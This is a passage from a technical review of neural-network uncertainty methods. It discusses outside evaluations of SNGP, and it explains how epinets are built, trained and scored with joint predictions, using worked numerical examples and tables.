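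In another test, they approximated the average softmax output with a formula that adds half of each logit's variance to its mean. In SNGP all classes share one variance, so the formula adds the same number to every logit and the variance has no effect on the softmax output. This version had an ECE of 0.058 on ImageNet and 0.041 on CIFAR-10. Its training loss included an extra penalty, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of a normal SNGP, but they suggest that SNGP's features and bounded logits don't guarantee good calibration without the variance.

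### Biomedical images

A medical classifier may receive images from a different laboratory or of the wrong tissue. Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, trained 18-layer residual networks from scratch on two tasks, classifying white blood cells and classifying amyloid plaques, the protein deposits associated with Alzheimer's disease. They compared SNGP with a plain network and ten-pass MC dropout, but not with temperature scaling or an ensemble.

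On ordinary test images, calibration hardly differed between the three methods. The ECE on blood cells was 0.004 for the plain network and for dropout, and 0.003 for SNGP. On plaques it was 0.006 for the plain network and 0.005 for the other two. All the networks were at least 98% accurate and well calibrated, so SNGP had almost no room to improve on the others.

OOD detection was very different. The score was one minus the network's confidence, and the AUROC values were:

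| Trained on | OOD images | Plain | Dropout | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells, another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Amyloid plaques (Wong) | 0.613 | 0.622 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Colorectal tissue (2018) | 0.394 | 0.405 | 0.998 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 0.495 | 1.000 |
| Plaques (Wong) | Blood cells | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.905 |
| Plaques (Wong) | Colorectal tissue (2018) | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.845 |
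| Plaques (Wong) | Heart tissue | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.961 |
| Plaques (Wong) | Plaques, another dataset (Tang) | 0.464 | 0.467 | 0.448 |

The plain blood-cell network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, so its AUROC was below 0.5. SNGP separated the two perfectly. These are the clearest gains for SNGP in any outside study, and they fit a method that responds to distance from the training data.

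However, most of the tests used images of a different tissue, which a hospital could often catch without a neural network. When the OOD images were plaques from another dataset, none of the methods did better than chance. Meleti and Nirschl point out that the two plaque datasets have the same classes and look alike. High confidence on the second dataset is appropriate if the network classifies it correctly, but they don't report its accuracy there. The AUROC alone therefore can't show whether SNGP failed or was right not to flag these images.

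### Epistemic uncertainty with a known answer

OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty only indirectly, because nobody knows the correct amount of epistemic uncertainty for a real input. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built regression tasks for which they could calculate the correct amount.

They took the inputs from 13 real datasets, such as chemical measurements of wine, and replaced the real targets with artificial ones. To do this, they drew a random function from a known prior distribution, applied it to each input and added noise of known variance. Because they knew the prior and the noise, they could use Bayes' rule to find which functions remained plausible after seeing the training data. These functions define the correct epistemic uncertainty at each input x:

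$$\text{EU}(x) = \operatorname{Var}[f(x)] + \bigl(m(x) - a(x)\bigr)^2$$

The variance is taken over the plausible functions f, m(x) is their average value, and a(x) is the trained model's prediction. Suppose the plausible functions give 2 or 4 at some input, with equal probability, and the model predicts 5. The variance is 1 and the squared gap between the average and the prediction is 4, so the epistemic uncertainty is 5. This equals the model's expected squared error before noise, because the model would be off by 3 or 1, and the average of 9 and 1 is 5.

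Most methods estimate only the first term, the spread of the functions that are plausible under the method, which does not measure systematic error in the prediction. The definition also avoids the opposite problem. If the true value happened to be 5, the model's error would be zero, but the training data would not have been enough to establish that the prediction was right.

Wizgall and colleagues built 312 tasks from three kinds of prior (Gaussian processes, Bayesian trees and small Bayesian neural networks), four patterns of noise and two ways of selecting the training data, and repeated each task with ten random seeds. They scored 17 methods by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a method ranks the inputs in the same order as the true uncertainty and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

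The correlations for epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. The two best methods were heteroscedastic SNGP, at 0.65, and a variational GP with separate functions for the signal and the noise. The same two methods were best at ranking aleatoric uncertainty, with correlations across all methods from 0.42 to 0.86. Deep kernel learning, which also puts a GP on learned features but has no spectral normalisation, reached only 0.38 for epistemic uncertainty.

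The best and worst methods were the same under all three priors, so the two winners' lead did not depend on the Gaussian-process prior. Methods still ranked inputs better when the true function came from a prior like their own. Every method, including SNGP, tracked the variance term better than the full epistemic uncertainty, so none fully captured its own systematic errors.

SNGP also separated the two kinds of uncertainty fairly well. Some correlation between them is correct, because noisy data makes a function harder to learn. The average rank correlation between the true noise and the true variance term was 0.42. The correlation between SNGP's estimates was 0.46, which exceeded the true correlation by only 0.04 when the truth was matched to the conditions of each task. The excess was 0.17 when Wizgall and colleagues used the full epistemic uncertainty as the reference. A deep ensemble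 did somewhat better on this measure, with an excess of 0.10.

This is the strongest outside evidence for SNGP, but it concerns only the ranking of the uncertainties, not their size. A method could rank every input correctly and still give uncertainties that are ten times too small. The tasks were also regressions on tabular data, where distance between inputs is more meaningful than for raw pixels, and the variational GP did just as well without a deep network.

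### When distance does not reveal the shift

Wizgall and colleagues also tested OOD detection. They trained models on eleven chemical measurements of white wines, then used them to distinguish red wines from new white ones. SNGP reached an AUROC of 0.976 and an ensemble reached 0.968. The Mahalanobis distance from the training data, a simple calculation that doesn't need a trained model, did about as well as SNGP, with an AUROC of 0.982.

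They then selected red and white wines at the same distances from the training data, so that distance alone could no longer separate them:

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Variational GP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on red and white labels | 0.997 | 0.954 |

SNGP's performance fell close to chance. Given the right labels, the classifier could still easily tell the matched wines apart. They differed mainly in their combinations of measurements, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The ensemble's members disagreed more about these unfamiliar combinations, and its median uncertainty was 1.49 times as high for red wines as for white. SNGP's median uncertainty was lower for red wines, at 0.85 times the value for white.

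The true variances don't support the conclusion that the ensemble estimated epistemic uncertainty better. In the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, the true variance was 1.36 times as high for the matched red wines, and using it as the OOD score gave an AUROC of only 0.643, so even a perfect estimate would have looked mediocre on this test. Among the white wines, SNGP followed the true variance much more closely than the ensemble did, with a rank correlation of 0.76 against 0.37 after removing the effect of distance.

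Both results can hold because SNGP was better at ranking wines within the familiar region but worse at detecting one particular shift. The comparison used a single pair of datasets, with about 134 matched wines of each colour, so it illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is. SNGP's original results on house numbers and the other CIFAR collection had the same pattern.

Wizgall and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Janis Postels and colleagues, *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, as evidence that single-pass methods can be competitive at OOD detection but poorly calibrated when the data shifts.

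### Spectral normalisation in other methods

In the 2022 ablations on CIFAR, SNGP worked about as well without spectral normalisation. Wizgall and colleagues tested spectral normalisation separately by adding it to eight other neural-network methods. Because it limits the weights, it might help simply by reducing overfitting, so they also tried strong weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, and retuned each network for both versions.

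The table shows how the rank correlation with true epistemic uncertainty changed, along with the squared prediction error as a fraction of the original network's:

| Method | Correlation, spectral normalisation | Correlation, weight decay | Error, spectral normalisation | Error, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | +0.103 | +0.049 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Laplace with a prior over functions | +0.108 | +0.046 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
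| Direct prediction of errors | +0.108 | +0.020 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Evidential learning | +0.109 | +0.023 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Deep ensemble | +0.002 | −0.001 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Ensemble on resampled data | −0.026 | −0.035 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| MC dropout | −0.006 | −0.020 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Sampling around the training path | −0.080 | −0.016 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The first four methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from the features of a single network, and each gained about 0.10 from spectral normalisation. Weight decay produced at most about half that gain. The other four compare different networks or versions of one network, and spectral normalisation did not improve their uncertainty estimates.

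Spectral normalisation also made the predictions much more accurate, which complicates the comparison. The true epistemic uncertainty includes the model's own systematic error, so improving accuracy changes the target, moving it closer to the variance term, which the methods track best. But the variance term doesn't depend on the model, and the first four methods' correlation with it also rose, by 0.08 to 0.26.

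Wizgall and colleagues tested whether preserved distances explained the better uncertainty estimates. For inputs that started close together, they measured the rank correlation between distances in the input and distances in the features. Spectral normalisation increased this correlation by 0.21 on average, and weight decay by only 0.01. For the two Laplace methods, uncertainty estimates also improved most in the networks where distance preservation improved most, even after controlling for accuracy. Error prediction and evidential learning showed no such relation, so spectral normalisation must have helped them in some other way.

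Deeper networks preserved distances less well and gained more from normalisation. This fits the theory, in which each extra block can distort distances further. But the networks had at most four residual blocks, and the automated search chose their depth, so this was not a controlled experiment on depth.

These results support spectral normalisation more than the CIFAR ablations did. A likely reason is that the tabular data had far fewer input dimensions than photographs, so the networks had less need to discard information. The researchers also searched for bounds between 0.5 and 3, whereas Liu and colleagues used 6 for images. The researchers did not test SNGP without spectral normalisation, and SNGP also differs from deep kernel learning in its output layer, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

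In the same experiment, Laplace with spectral normalisation, a simpler method than SNGP, came close to SNGP's ranking of epistemic uncertainty. Spectral normalisation raised Laplace's AUROC on the full wine test from 0.933 to 0.982, slightly above SNGP's 0.976. On this kind of data, much of SNGP's advantage may be available without random cosine features.

### Deep ensembles

The original results suggested that one SNGP could roughly match a deep ensemble in ECE, though usually not in log loss. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest outside comparison of the two, a benchmark in *probly*, a software library for uncertainty methods. They trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, fine-tuned 50-layer ones on ImageNet, and averaged the results over three runs.

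One of their tests was selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when it is uncertain. They removed the most uncertain predictions a few at a time, measured the accuracy of the rest, and took the area under the resulting curve. They also measured the AUROC for OOD images that resembled the training classes (near) and for images that didn't (far):

| Method | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
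|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| MC dropout | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| SNGP | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

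SNGP was worse than both the plain network and the ensemble in every column. This contradicts the original experiments, in which SNGP detected unfamiliar images better than a plain network on every pair of datasets.

Tuning is one likely cause of SNGP's weak results. Hofman and colleagues used fixed settings for SNGP, including a spectral-norm bound of 6 and 1,024 random features. On ImageNet they also scaled the random projection by 0.05, which is equivalent to a length scale of 20, ten times what Liu and colleagues recommend. All the ImageNet networks started from ordinary pretrained weights, so SNGP had only 20 epochs to adapt to the spectral-norm constraint and a new output layer. The short adaptation can't explain the CIFAR-10 results, because those networks were trained from scratch.

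Spectral normalisation of the backbone is unlikely to be the main problem, because DDU, which uses it without a GP layer, beat the plain network in all three tests on CIFAR-10. DDU scored 0.995, 0.899 and 0.935.

The choice of uncertainty score may also affect the results. For OOD detection, Hofman and colleagues used only the epistemic part of SNGP's uncertainty, estimated from 100 random draws, while Liu and colleagues and Meleti and Nirschl used the confidence of the final prediction. Small changes to a score can affect results as much as changing the method. On ImageNet, temperature scaling alone raised the plain network's far-OOD AUROC by 0.024, twice the gap between SNGP and the plain network.

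A third test, active learning, suggests that SNGP had a more basic problem with training. The model repeatedly chose which examples people should label next, and the score was its average accuracy over all rounds. On a dataset of handwritten letters, a plain network that chose examples at random scored 0.934. SNGP scored 0.286 when it chose by epistemic uncertainty and 0.241 when it chose by total uncertainty. By the last round, SNGP had labels for 11,000 of the roughly 16,000 training examples, so a poor choice of examples can't account for such low accuracy, and the classifier itself must have trained badly. Several other methods, including DUQ and evidential learning, also failed on this dataset.

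The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what a well-tuned SNGP can do, but good evidence that SNGP doesn't work reliably with default settings. A deep ensemble has an advantage here because each member is an ordinary network that people already know how to train.

Ensembles may also detect some shifts that SNGP misses. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the strongest uncertainty estimates to methods whose members settle on different solutions during training, and a single SNGP has no such members. The ensemble also did better on the wines matched for distance.

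Whether SNGP matches an ensemble therefore depends on the task. SNGP ranked epistemic uncertainty better than an ensemble on the tabular regressions, and it can detect inputs far from the training data just as well. On photographs, the evidence that it matches an ensemble is mainly the ECE values that Liu and colleagues reported. The outside comparisons with ensembles measured rankings and accuracy, so they are not evidence for or against those values.

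## The epinet, a small network added to a frozen backbone

An epinet lets a single network produce the kind of disagreement between predictions that a deep ensemble gets from several networks. The backbone can be an ordinary pretrained classifier whose weights stay fixed while the epinet trains.

### Epistemic neural networks

Osband and colleagues define an epistemic neural network as a function f(x, z) together with a reference distribution. Here x is the input, f returns one logit per class, and z is the epistemic index, drawn from the reference distribution. The probability of class y for a single input is an average over the index:

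$$p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\text{softmax}(f(x, z))_y\bigr]$$

Many existing methods fit this form. For an ensemble of K networks, z is a whole number drawn uniformly from 1 to K, and f(x, z) is the output of member z. For MC dropout, z determines which units are off. For SNGP, z determines which set of output weights is drawn from the Gaussian distribution around the trained ones. An ordinary network also fits, with an output that does not depend on z.

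A network can fit the form and still give poor uncertainty estimates. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proved that if the dropout rate is fixed, duplicating the whole training set doesn't change the distribution of dropout's predictions, so a network trained on a thousand observations of the same result is exactly as uncertain as one trained on a single observation.

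Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution over a network's weights, are also a special case of epistemic neural networks, with z determining a random draw of the weights. Osband and colleagues proved that every Bayesian neural network can be written this way, but that not every epistemic neural network can be written as a Bayesian one. Their counterexample starts from a linear model, θᵀx, whose output at x = 0 is zero whatever the weights are. Adding a term that depends only on z makes that output vary, which no distribution over θ can reproduce.

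An epinet also adds its variation directly to the logits, so its output may not match that of any set of backbone weights. It therefore needs much less computation than a method that has to find many plausible sets of weights. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024), a paper on recommending new content at Facebook, states that an ensemble typically needs about 100 members, which is infeasible for a model the size of Facebook's recommendation model. However, an epinet doesn't generally follow Bayes' rule, so experiments are needed to establish whether its variation is a sensible size.

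### Architecture

The output of a network with an epinet is a sum of three terms:

$$f(x, z) = \mu(x) + L\bigl(\text{sg}[h(x)],\, z\bigr) + P(x, z)$$

The first term, μ(x), is the backbone's usual logits. L is a small learnable network that receives the backbone's features h(x) and the index z. P is the prior network, whose random weights never change. Only the last two terms depend on z, so all the disagreement comes from them.

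The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the features as constants, so errors in the epinet's output can't change the layers that produced those features. A frozen backbone doesn't change anyway, so the stop gradient matters only when the backbone and epinet train together. Osband and colleagues found that using it in that case made networks perform well on new data more reliably.

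The learnable network has the form

$$L(h, z) = \text{mlp}([h, z])^\top z$$

The epinet joins the features and the index z into one list and passes it through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. The MLP outputs a matrix with one row per index dimension and one column per class. Multiplying the transpose of this matrix by z gives one correction per class. Suppose there are two classes, z is (0.5, −1), and the matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 2). The correction to the first logit is 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 0.5, and the correction to the second is 0.5 × (−1) − 1 × 2 = −2.5.

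If the matrix depended only on the features, the corrections would follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, much like SNGP's logits. Because the MLP also takes the index z as input, the matrix can change with z, so the distribution can take other shapes.

For ImageNet, the backbone was a pretrained residual network and z had 30 dimensions, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The MLP had one hidden layer of 50 units. Its output matrix therefore had 30 rows and 1,000 columns.

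The prior network for ImageNet had two parts. One was a copy of the learnable network's architecture with its own random weights. The other was a set of 30 tiny convolutional networks that read the raw image instead of the features. Each had three convolutional layers, with 4, 8 and 8 channels, followed by a linear layer that produced 1,000 logits. If $p_i(x)$ is the output of the i-th network, this part of the prior is

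$$\sum_{i=1}^{30} z_i\, p_i(x)$$

Each value of z mixes the 30 random functions in different proportions. For each class, the variance of the mixture is the sum of the functions' squared outputs for that class.

The softmax still represents aleatoric uncertainty, as in an ordinary classifier. Regression has no softmax, so *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) pairs the epinet with a separate output that predicts the noise variance at each input.

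### One training step and one prediction

A training step is much like an ordinary one. The algorithm draws a batch of labelled examples and a few random indices (five in the ImageNet experiments). It computes the logits and log loss for every combination of example and index, adds a penalty on large weights, and adjusts the learnable network to reduce the total. The ImageNet epinet trained for 9 epochs, compared with 90 for the backbone.

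The loss applies to each value of the index z separately, so every version of the network has to fit the labels by itself. Averaging the probabilities over z before taking the log loss would be a different objective, because one version could then make up for another's errors.

For each prediction, the backbone processes the input once. The epinet then runs with many randomly drawn indices, 1,000 in these experiments, and the softmax outputs are averaged. The same runs show how much the outputs vary. *TerraBind* (2026), which predicts how strongly molecules bind, adds an epinet to a frozen backbone, with a 256-dimensional index and a random MLP as the prior. Its statistics also settled after about 1,000 draws.

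### Why disagreement remains where data is scarce

The log loss does not reward disagreement between index values, and at the training examples it discourages it. Suppose two index values give the correct one of two classes logits of 1 and 3, with the other class at 0. Their log losses are 0.31 and 0.05, which average 0.18. If both gave a logit of 2, the average would be only 0.13. An epinet with only a learnable part would therefore tend to stop depending on the index z at the training examples, and nothing would make its output vary with z elsewhere.

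The fixed prior supplies that variation. It comes from the 2018 paper, in which Osband and colleagues gave each ensemble member its own random, untrainable function and trained the rest of the member so that the sum fitted the data. In an epinet, each index value corresponds to an ensemble member. Training pushes the learnable network to cancel the prior's effect wherever it causes errors on training examples, but provides no signal to do so in regions without data.

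The following figures are invented to show the effect. The backbone gives both a familiar and an unfamiliar input a two-class logit of 2, and the prior adds 3 for one index value and subtracts 3 for another:

| Input | Index | Backbone | Prior | Learned correction | Total logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A | 2 | +3 | −2.7 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| Familiar | B | 2 | −3 | +2.7 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
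| Unfamiliar | A | 2 | +3 | −0.3 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| Unfamiliar | B | 2 | −3 | +0.3 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

The average probability is 0.88 for the familiar input, the same as without an epinet, and 0.66 for the unfamiliar one.

This depends on the cancellation staying close to the training data. The learned correction also generalises to new inputs, and if it generalises too far, it removes the disagreement where no data supports doing so. The penalty on weights counteracts this by keeping the learnable network's output small unless fitting the data requires a larger one.

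In classification, training mainly cancels the prior when it pushes an example away from its correct class. When the prior pushes an example towards its correct class, the loss hardly changes, since logits of 6 and 12 both give a probability above 0.99. The logits for familiar inputs can therefore stay widely spread even when the probabilities barely differ, so it is safer to measure disagreement between the probabilities.

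*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same combination of a learnable part and a prior in agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. The learnable part adapts where recorded experience is plentiful, and elsewhere the prior's variation makes the agent's estimates more cautious.

### The linear case

For linear regression, one can compare an epinet with the exact Bayesian answer. Osband and colleagues consider data in which the true weights have a Gaussian prior and the labels have Gaussian noise. With prior variance 1, their linear epinet is

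$$f(x, z) = \zeta^\top x + z^\top(\eta + P_0)\,x$$

Training sets ζ and η, while $P_0$ stays fixed and has a random vector of length 1 as each of its columns. The loss is squared error plus a penalty on the weights. Each training example i also gets a fixed random vector $c_i$ of length 1, and the target for index z is

$$y_i + \sigma\, c_i^\top z$$

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Since z is standard normal, the added term is random noise of the same size as the real noise, and each index value sees its own noisy copy of the labels.

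By the theorem, with the right penalty, the distribution of f over random z converges to the exact Bayesian posterior as the index dimension grows. The mean is exact in any dimension, but the covariance needs a large one because the proof relies on random vectors being nearly perpendicular in high dimensions.

In a case with two features, the noise variance and prior variance are both 1. Nine training examples have the value 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Bayes' rule adds the precisions, so the first weight has a precision of 9 + 1 = 10 and a variance of 0.1. The second weight keeps its prior variance of 1.

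Solving for the trained epinet shows why it gives the same numbers. For the first feature, the learnable part cancels nine tenths of the prior and adds a tenth of each $c_i$. This leaves a tenth of the sum of ten vectors, nine from the label noise and one from the prior. If they are perpendicular, the squared length of the sum is 10, and the variance is 10/100 = 0.1. The data gives no reason to change η for the second feature, so it stays at zero.

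| | First feature (nine observations) | Second feature (none) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the prior cancelled | 90% | 0% |
| Variance from what is left of the prior | 0.01 | 1 |
| Variance from the label noise | 0.09 | 0 |
| Total variance | 0.10 | 1 |

In practice the ten vectors are only approximately perpendicular, so the variance for the first feature would typically be off by about 0.02 with an index dimension of 30. With a dimension of 8, the error would be about 0.05, which is half the correct variance. Reducing the error to 0.004 takes around 1,000 dimensions.

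Osband and colleagues call the theorem a sanity check. Its setting differs greatly from their main experiments, which used a nonlinear network, log loss and no label noise. In the final version of the paper, they also tried a linear epinet on a two-class problem with two features and compared it with a slow sampling method that should be close to exact. The two uncertainty maps looked broadly similar but differed significantly, because a linear epinet represents uncertainty about the weights as Gaussian and the true posterior after seeing class labels is not Gaussian. Osband and colleagues expect nonlinear epinets to do better.

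### When bootstrap noise helps

Without the label noise, the first feature in the example would have a variance of 0.01, a tenth of the correct value. Making the prior variance ten times larger would fix this but would also raise the second feature's variance to 10, so no single prior scale is right for both.

*Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for large linear ensembles with random priors and the correct mean. The ensembles' error has a lower bound that is zero only if the signal-to-noise ratio is the same in every direction, and that grows as the ratios become more unequal. The paper also proves that without priors or noise, all members of a linear ensemble are identical, because the loss has a single minimum.

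If the labels are almost free of noise, leaving out the added label noise does little harm. With a noise variance of 0.01, nine observations should reduce the first feature's variance to 0.001. An epinet trained without added label noise would bring it closer to zero, but both values are tiny compared with the second feature's variance of 1.

For classification, the added noise takes the form of a bootstrap, which trains each version of a model on a different random subset of the data. The epinet does this by leaving example i out of the loss for index z unless

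$$c_i^\top z > \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and p is the proportion to omit. For p = 0.25, the threshold is −0.67. A given index value always omits the same examples, just as an ensemble member would if it had its own fixed training set.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the idea on ensembles of ten image networks. On ordinary CIFAR-10, where nearly all the labels are correct, bootstrapping gave no advantage over an ensemble with a well-tuned prior, and omitting half the examples made the predictions worse. They then gave wrong labels to 25% of the images in five of the ten classes. With these labels, omitting 10% or 25% of the examples clearly improved the joint predictions, and omitting 10% also improved the predictions for single images. The random priors gave almost no benefit on these corrupted labels.

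On artificial problems, bootstrapping also made the choice of prior scale matter less. It made little difference when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for all of them. Osband and colleagues did not use bootstrapping in their main epinet experiments, reasoning that identical images in image benchmarks almost always have the same label.

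### Sensitivity to the settings

Osband and colleagues varied one setting at a time on two tasks. The first was the Neural Testbed, a collection of artificial two-class problems whose data comes from random networks, where they trained the backbone and epinet together. The second was ImageNet, with a frozen 50-layer residual network as the backbone. "Single" below means the log loss or a similar score for one input at a time, and "joint" means the score for several inputs together.

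| Setting | Neural Testbed | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Index dimension | 4 to 12: larger improved both scores | 10 to 40: larger improved joint, not reliably single |
| Prior scale | 0.03 to 3: smaller improved single, both extremes hurt joint | 0 to 4: large values quickly hurt performance |
| Weight penalty | 0 to 2: very small and very large values hurt | 0 to 0.01: fairly robust, a large value helped joint and slightly hurt single |
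| Hidden layers in the learnable network | 0 to 3: little effect | 1 or 2: the second layer hurt both scores |
| Width of the prior networks | 2 to 50: wider helped, then levelled off | Not varied |
| Indices per training step | Not varied | 1 to 16: little effect |

The prior scale needs the most careful tuning. It multiplies the prior network's output and so controls how much predictions disagree, much as the kernel amplitude does in SNGP. In the Testbed results, the best value depends on the score. A small scale is better for predictions on single inputs, because any part of the prior that training fails to cancel adds noise to them. Joint predictions, however, need enough disagreement to reflect the network's epistemic uncertainty. Each new value requires retraining the epinet, because the learnable network learns to offset a prior of a particular size.

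The ImageNet ablations varied the scale of each of the prior's two parts while keeping the other at 1. Both ranges included zero, but no run set both scales to zero, so the ablations don't measure how much of the epinet's performance comes from having a prior at all.

Dividing the trained network's logits by a temperature below 1 improved the ImageNet results, most of all for joint predictions. The epinet probably needed this boost because averaging over many indices lowers confidence, as in an ensemble, and because the training labels had been softened slightly. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the baselines' temperatures too.

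### What a frozen backbone can't recover

Feature collapse limits an epinet as it limits SNGP's output layer, because the learnable network and the copy of its architecture in the prior get information about the input only from the backbone's features. An epinet has no equivalent of spectral normalisation to prevent the collapse. Training the backbone and epinet together doesn't help, because the stop gradient keeps the epinet from influencing the features.

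The small convolutional networks in the ImageNet prior partly avoid this problem because they take the image itself as input. Suppose one of them outputs 2 for the training images with certain features and 5 for an unfamiliar image with the same features. The learnable network receives only the features, so it subtracts 2 in both cases, leaving 0 for the training images and 3 for the unfamiliar one. The remainder is multiplied by a random component of z, so predictions for the unfamiliar image disagree across samples of z.

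But the network could equally output 2 for the unfamiliar image, because its weights are random and its output may have little to do with what the image shows. The opposite problem can arise with familiar images if the output varies between training images that share the same features. The learnable network can then cancel only the average, so some disagreement remains despite plenty of data.

Lu, Osband and colleagues tested the same ImageNet epinets on ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside the 1,000 training classes (*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, 2022). The epinet separated these from familiar images slightly better than its backbone did, but not much better than chance. They scored each image by the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the test doesn't show whether disagreement between predictions at different index values would have worked better.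 They concluded that the network needs a stronger prior for unfamiliar inputs, and suggested data augmentation as one way to provide it.

Another option is to take information from earlier in the backbone, before the final layers have discarded it. An epinet can do this, since by definition its input can include any of the backbone's internal values. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) takes a related approach without an epinet. It records a frozen network's internal values on training data, then places Gaussian processes at selected layers and carries their variances forward to the output. The original predictions stay the same, and each takes a single pass with no random draws. An input that looks unusual at an inner layer can then raise the uncertainty even if its final features look familiar, provided the later layers don't suppress the variance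 along with whatever made the input unusual.

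## Joint predictions and how epinets are scored

An epinet's marginal prediction for an input averages its class probabilities over the random index. ECE and ordinary log loss use only these averages, so they can't directly measure how much the output varies with the index. Joint predictions depend on this variation, so Osband and colleagues judge epinets mainly by them.

### Rabbit or duck

Their example is a drawing that people label as either a rabbit or a duck. Suppose two models both give each label a probability of 0.5. According to the "split" model, half of all people see a rabbit and half see a duck, and more data won't change that. According to the "one-answer" model, everyone sees the same animal, but the training data hasn't shown which. Their predictions differ once two people label the drawing:

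| Labels from two people | Split model | One-answer model |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The joint log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to the whole combination of labels. If both people say "rabbit", the loss is 1.39 for the split model and 0.69 for the one-answer model. If ten people all say "rabbit", the loss is 6.93 for the split model and still 0.69 for the one-answer model.

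The one-answer model incurs no log loss after the first label because that label determines the rest. More generally, the joint log loss is the sum of the ordinary log losses the model incurs when labels arrive one at a time and it updates by Bayes' rule after each, as Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) explain in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*.

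A model doesn't score better simply because its uncertainty is epistemic. If the two people disagree, the split model's loss is still 1.39, but the one-answer model's loss is infinite.

### The joint prediction formula

For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_\tau$, an epinet gives the labels $y_1, \dots, y_\tau$ the probability

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \text{softmax}\bigl(f(x_t, z)\bigr)_{y_t}\right]$$

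To estimate the joint probability of the labels, one draws an index z, uses it for all τ inputs, multiplies the probabilities of the labels, and averages this product over many indices. Averaging before multiplying would treat the labels as independent, as an ordinary network must.

Suppose half the index values give "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The marginal probability is 0.5, but the joint probability that two people both say "rabbit" is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. After one person says "rabbit", the probability that the next person will too is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. If ten people all say "rabbit", the joint log loss is 1.75, which is much closer to the one-answer model's loss than to the split model's.

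SNGP can also make joint predictions by drawing one set of output weights and using it for every input. Its mean-field formula gives only marginal probabilities, so it can't be used for joint predictions.

### What joint predictions do for decisions

Some decisions depend on several outcomes at once. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, give the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. The viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types, with these probabilities of enjoying each film:

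| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Type 2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Films C and D have the highest averages, but a viewer of either type has a 13% chance of disliking both, whereas a viewer would almost never dislike both A and B.

Osband and colleagues proved that even perfect marginal predictions can leave decisions no better than random guesses. For any number of labels τ, there is a decision problem with rewards r between 0 and 1 in which

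$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a, y)] = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[r(\hat a, y)] \le \mathbb{E}[r(\tilde a, y)] < 1$$

Here y stands for all the labels, $\tilde a$ is a random action, and $\hat a$ is the action that looks best if one multiplies the correct marginal probabilities, with ties broken at random.

In their counterexample, each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but all the labels are the same. An action is a list of τ signs, and its reward is

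$$r(a, y) = 1 - \frac{(a_1 y_1 + \dots + a_\tau y_\tau)^2}{\tau^2}$$

With two labels, the rewards are:

| Action | Expected reward if labels were independent | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 0.5 | 0 |
| +, − | 0.5 | 1 |
| −, + | 0.5 | 1 |
| −, − | 0.5 | 0 |

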